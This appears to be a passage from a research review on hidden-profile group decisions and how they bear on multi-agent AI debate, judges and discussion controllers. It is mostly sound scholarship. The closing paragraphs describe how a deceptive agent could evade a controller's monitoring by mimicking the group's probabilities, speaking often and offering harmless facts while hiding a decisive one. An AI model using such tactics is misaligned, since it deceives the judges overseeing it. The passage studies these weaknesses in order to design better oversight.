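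Groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven merits and three defects, while the other three had four merits and six defects each. Each member read six facts about each candidate, with three merits and three defects for C but four merits and two defects for each of the others. The instructions said that members held some unique facts and that one candidate was clearly the best.

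| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% (19 of 19) |

It made no difference whether two of the three members agreed or all three preferred different candidates. The 12 successful groups in the second row chose someone whom none of their members had preferred, a result that a vote on their first answers could not have produced. But the difference between the first two rows was only just significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers couldn't assign preferences at random, so students who preferred C from the start may have differed from the others in other ways.

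Members who agree can name their favourite and stop, and one group did so without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed also said more about candidate C, even when nobody preferred C. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' analysis suggests that this extra discussion of C explains why they did better, and that it came mainly from fuller discussion and partly from less one-sided discussion.

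The way the facts were divided probably helped too. All the private facts about the wrong candidates were defects, so supporters of each wrong candidate had a reason to mention the other's defects. Together they could discredit both, as debaters for West City and East Town might rule out both towns. The A/B example has only one wrong option, so this can't happen there, and any disagreement means that somebody already prefers A.

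Many of the unsuccessful groups had probably heard enough to choose C. A typical member starts by scoring C at zero and a rival at +2, and the other two members hold four more merits of C and four defects of that rival. If they mention a fraction *p* of these facts, C's score becomes 4*p* and the rival's 2 − 4*p*, so C leads once *p* exceeds a quarter. Across all the groups with scattered facts, members mentioned 55 per cent of the unshared facts, but only 35 per cent of the groups chose C. Members worked from memory, so some may have forgotten facts, but the gap also fits the evidence that people discount facts that contradict their preference.

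### Real and assigned disagreement

A group whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: those who agreed with the position they had to argue, those who disagreed with it, and those whose own view nobody knew. Real dissent did more than any of the three to raise the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

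The difference doesn't seem to come from the arguments themselves. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes a related experiment in which participants discussed a compensation case with people whose messages the researchers had written in advance. One of them argued for a much higher sum than the others did. The arguments were identical for all participants, but some believed that this was the person's true opinion and others believed that the experimenter had asked for it. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, devil's advocates mostly led people to think of more reasons for their original view. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is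 pretending.

Role-played dissent can still be useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, though the improvement may have come from the structure they gave the discussion. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that a devil's advocate told to disclose what they know should be especially helpful in a hidden profile, but calls the experimental support for devil's advocates mixed.

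An AI debater with an assigned side is formally a devil's advocate, since someone else chose its position and the judge knows this. But both debaters have assigned sides, so the judge has no reason to discount one more than the other. Nemeth's participants also had their own opinions to defend, while a debate judge may start with none. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' protocol is closer to a real dissenter, because it is free to agree with the proposer. Training can remove this advantage, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to object almost every time.

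In a hidden profile, real dissent also helps identify who holds private evidence. Suppose one of four agents holds a decisive fact, and an agent dissents 60 per cent of the time if it has the fact and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. An agent that dissents voluntarily then has a 67 per cent chance of holding the fact. If the organiser assigns the dissenting role at random, the chance is still 25 per cent, so the dissent doesn't help a judge decide whom to question. Assigned dissent can still prolong a discussion and prompt others to speak, which may be why adding one dissenting agent roughly doubled accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments.

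### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

Real dissent helps only if agents express it. Mansuri and colleagues modelled discussions in which agents may hide their dissent. They measured an agent's private answer by asking it the question separately and telling it that nobody would see the reply. In the model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's publicly adopts the majority's answer with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. If it does not publicly adopt the majority's answer, it states its own and may reconsider after seeing others disagree. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how far this reconsideration favours the right answer.

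If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who are privately right by about

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The correct minority therefore grows only if *c*, the proportion of the time that agents hide their dissent, is below γ/(γ + *a*). When *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55 per cent. With these values, the minority grows by 27 per cent per round if agents hide their dissent 30 per cent of the time, but shrinks by 17 per cent per round if they hide it 70 per cent of the time.

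Agents hid their dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold. Reasoning models hid their dissent less often than other models, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily in private. This kept them above the threshold on Mansuri and colleagues' own hidden-profile task. Making every agent state its private answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. In the other three, public and private answers already matched.

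The model tracks agents' answers but not their evidence, which limits what it can show about hidden profiles. Groups with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, and they did so when agents shared hidden clues. Agents were least likely to hide their dissent on HiddenBench, where a single clue can rule out an option and so give its holder a clear reason to object.

### Telling the group who knows what

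An organiser who knows how the evidence is divided can tell the group. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had some unique clues. When everyone knew which member had extra clues about each suspect, groups discussed more of the unshared clues and identified the culprit more often. Telling members privately about their own area of expertise didn't have this benefit.

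*Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling During Collective Recall and Decision Making* (Stewart and Stasser, 1995) found that public expert roles increased the proportion of unshared facts that groups mentioned, whether they had to choose a candidate or just remember the facts. In the memory task, groups with expert roles also kept more of the unshared facts in their written record. This suggests that expert roles make a fact's holder more likely to mention it and also make the fact more believable when nobody else can confirm it.

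Naming one expert isn't enough if several people hold private facts. In another experiment, experts contributed more information than other members, especially when the group knew who the experts were, but they didn't lead anyone else to contribute more.

How a fact is labelled may matter for AI agents, since the model in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* gave less weight to facts labelled as held by fewer agents. It may therefore be better to tell a judge that one agent has read the dam operator's log than that only one agent knows about the dam, because the first description explains why the other agents can't confirm the fact. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording would remove the bias.

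### An algorithm for choosing who speaks

*Consilience*, the system that Babu and colleagues developed in 2026, tries to draw out private facts without knowing who holds them. A controller, which doesn't answer the question itself, manages the discussion as follows:

1. Each agent reports a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages these probabilities.
2. The program measures the state of the discussion. Uncertainty is zero if the average puts all its weight on one answer and one if it spreads the weight evenly. Disagreement is the average distance between each agent's probabilities and the group's. The program also rates how much the last message repeated and how much new evidence it contained, and counts the words so far.
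3. The controller chooses one of four requests. It can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, seek one new fact, or route the discussion to an agent that has said little.
4. For a challenge or clarification, the program picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. For the other two requests, it picks the agent that has spoken least.
5. That agent writes one message that everyone can read, and the cycle starts again. When the discussion ends, the agents vote.

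The program also checks for premature consensus. It calculates a warning score if, early in the discussion, the leading answer's average probability, *p*, is above 0.7 and the latest message's score for new evidence, *g*, is below 0.3. The warning score is *p*(1 − *g*). Suppose the evacuation group gives West City an average probability of 0.75 and an agent repeats that its hotels have supplies. If this message scores 0.1 for new evidence, the warning score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A controller that follows fixed rules would then issue a challenge. The agent furthest from the group's view might be the one that knows about the dam.

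Before committing to a request, the program tries all four in separate copies of the discussion. It scores each result by combining the measures from step 2 with the premature-consensus warning, then calculates how far the controller's choice falls below the best one. If the gap exceeds a limit set from earlier discussions, the program uses the best request instead. Under suitable assumptions, this gives a statistical guarantee about how often the controller's own choice falls within the limit in a given round. But as Babu and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee applies to the program's own score for the discussion and doesn't ensure that the group will find the right answer.

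### What produces the improvement

The rule-based controller raised average accuracy on HiddenBench from 26 per cent with a fixed speaking order to 83 per cent. Those two figures probably come from different numbers of tasks, because the controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the fixed-order scores fit 65 tasks with three runs each. In the appendix, all the scores fit the full 65 tasks, and the rule-based controller averages 82 per cent and the fixed order 27 per cent for the same 12 models. The difference in tasks therefore explains almost none of the gap. The appendix results also leave out the step that checks each request against the alternatives, so that step doesn't explain the gap either.

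The prompts are a more serious problem for the comparison. They label some facts as visible only to the agent receiving them, and tell agents to share evidence that would help the group. HiddenBench agents normally get no hint that their facts differ, and the fixed-order groups appear to have followed that procedure. Li and colleagues' GPT-4.1 groups did better with either kind of prompt, though they were still wrong more often than right. Prompts alone could therefore explain much of the improvement, though probably not all.

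The requests also come close to forcing disclosure. On most HiddenBench tasks, each of four agents holds one decisive clue. Four consecutive requests for relevant evidence, each sent to whoever has spoken least, will reach every agent once. A fixed speaking order with the same requests would do this too. Babu and colleagues didn't report final accuracy for that group, but they compared ways of choosing the speaker while keeping the request the same. Their method improved the program's score slightly more than taking turns did, but taking turns was marginally ahead on a second measure. The content of the request seems to matter more than the choice of speaker.

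Leaving out one request at a time gives some idea of which mattered most:

| Request left out | Average change in accuracy | Change for a controller that could end the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Route | −4.6 points | −13.8 points |
| Seek evidence | −3.8 points | −12.3 points |
| Challenge | −1.2 points | 0 |
| Clarify | 0 | −1.5 points |

Each task accounts for about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Routing and seeking evidence are near substitutes, since both prompt the least-heard agent for a decisive fact. No experiment removed both, and when only one is removed the other largely compensates, so the table probably understates their combined effect.

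Stopping too soon also reduced accuracy. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the program picked at random among the requests that its check allowed. Two controllers that let discussions run for nearly ten messages reached 83 per cent accuracy. The rule-based controller reached 64.5 per cent with an average of only 3.2 messages, and three messages are too few for all four agents to speak. It had scored 91 per cent with this model when it chose its own requests, so choosing well may matter more when discussions are short.

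The advantage was smaller on a second set of tasks, in which agents planned a group trip and the best plan depended on adding up several preferences from each traveller. The best controller reached 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a fixed speaking order. One well-aimed request can bring out an agent's only clue, but may bring out only part of a longer list.

### What a judge could borrow

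A facilitator can help people pool facts without knowing any of them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 138 three-person groups, each choosing among three candidates for a university post. After new messages, a language model rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, the model sent the corresponding message, either privately to one member or to the whole group.

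| Facilitation | Groups in which all three members chose correctly | Private facts about the best candidate mentioned, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 56.5% | 2.3 |

Only messages to the whole group significantly increased the number of private facts members shared, and even those groups didn't mention most of them. Private messages improved decisions just as much, so sharing more facts can't fully explain the improvement. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Both kinds of facilitation made unanimity more likely, which wouldn't help a single judge. The task was also easier than a standard hidden profile, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member already leaned towards the right one. The experiment doesn't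 show which of the three kinds of message helped.

A debate judge could use a similar approach but would need different measures from those in *Consilience*. Debaters with assigned sides always disagree and usually speak equally often, so neither disagreement nor silence would show the judge whom to question. If the judge has a list of which debater has read which documents, it could ask about the documents nobody has quoted. It could also track its own confidence and ask for evidence against the leading answer if it becomes confident after hearing little that is new. These questions should be open, since Park and colleagues' coordinator lost facts by asking for only part of what a participant knew.

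All of this is much less reliable if an agent wants to hide something. *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* found that people in a competitive setting withhold unshared facts on purpose. An agent in *Consilience* could avoid challenges by reporting probabilities close to the group's average, and avoid requests for evidence by speaking often. If the program did call on it, the agent could offer a new but harmless fact. In the evacuation example, it might reveal that one of West City's hotels has a generator. If that message scored 0.3 or more for new evidence, the warning of premature consensus would fall to zero, even though the group hadn't heard about the dam.

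A judge who knows that the agent has read the dam operator's log is harder to evade. The judge can ask what the log records about water releases and have software check the agent's quotation against the log. If the agent refuses to answer, the judge has better grounds for suspicion than if the agent might never have seen the log. But this helps only with documents the judge knows about, and a judge who can't read the log may not realise that they should ask about water releases.
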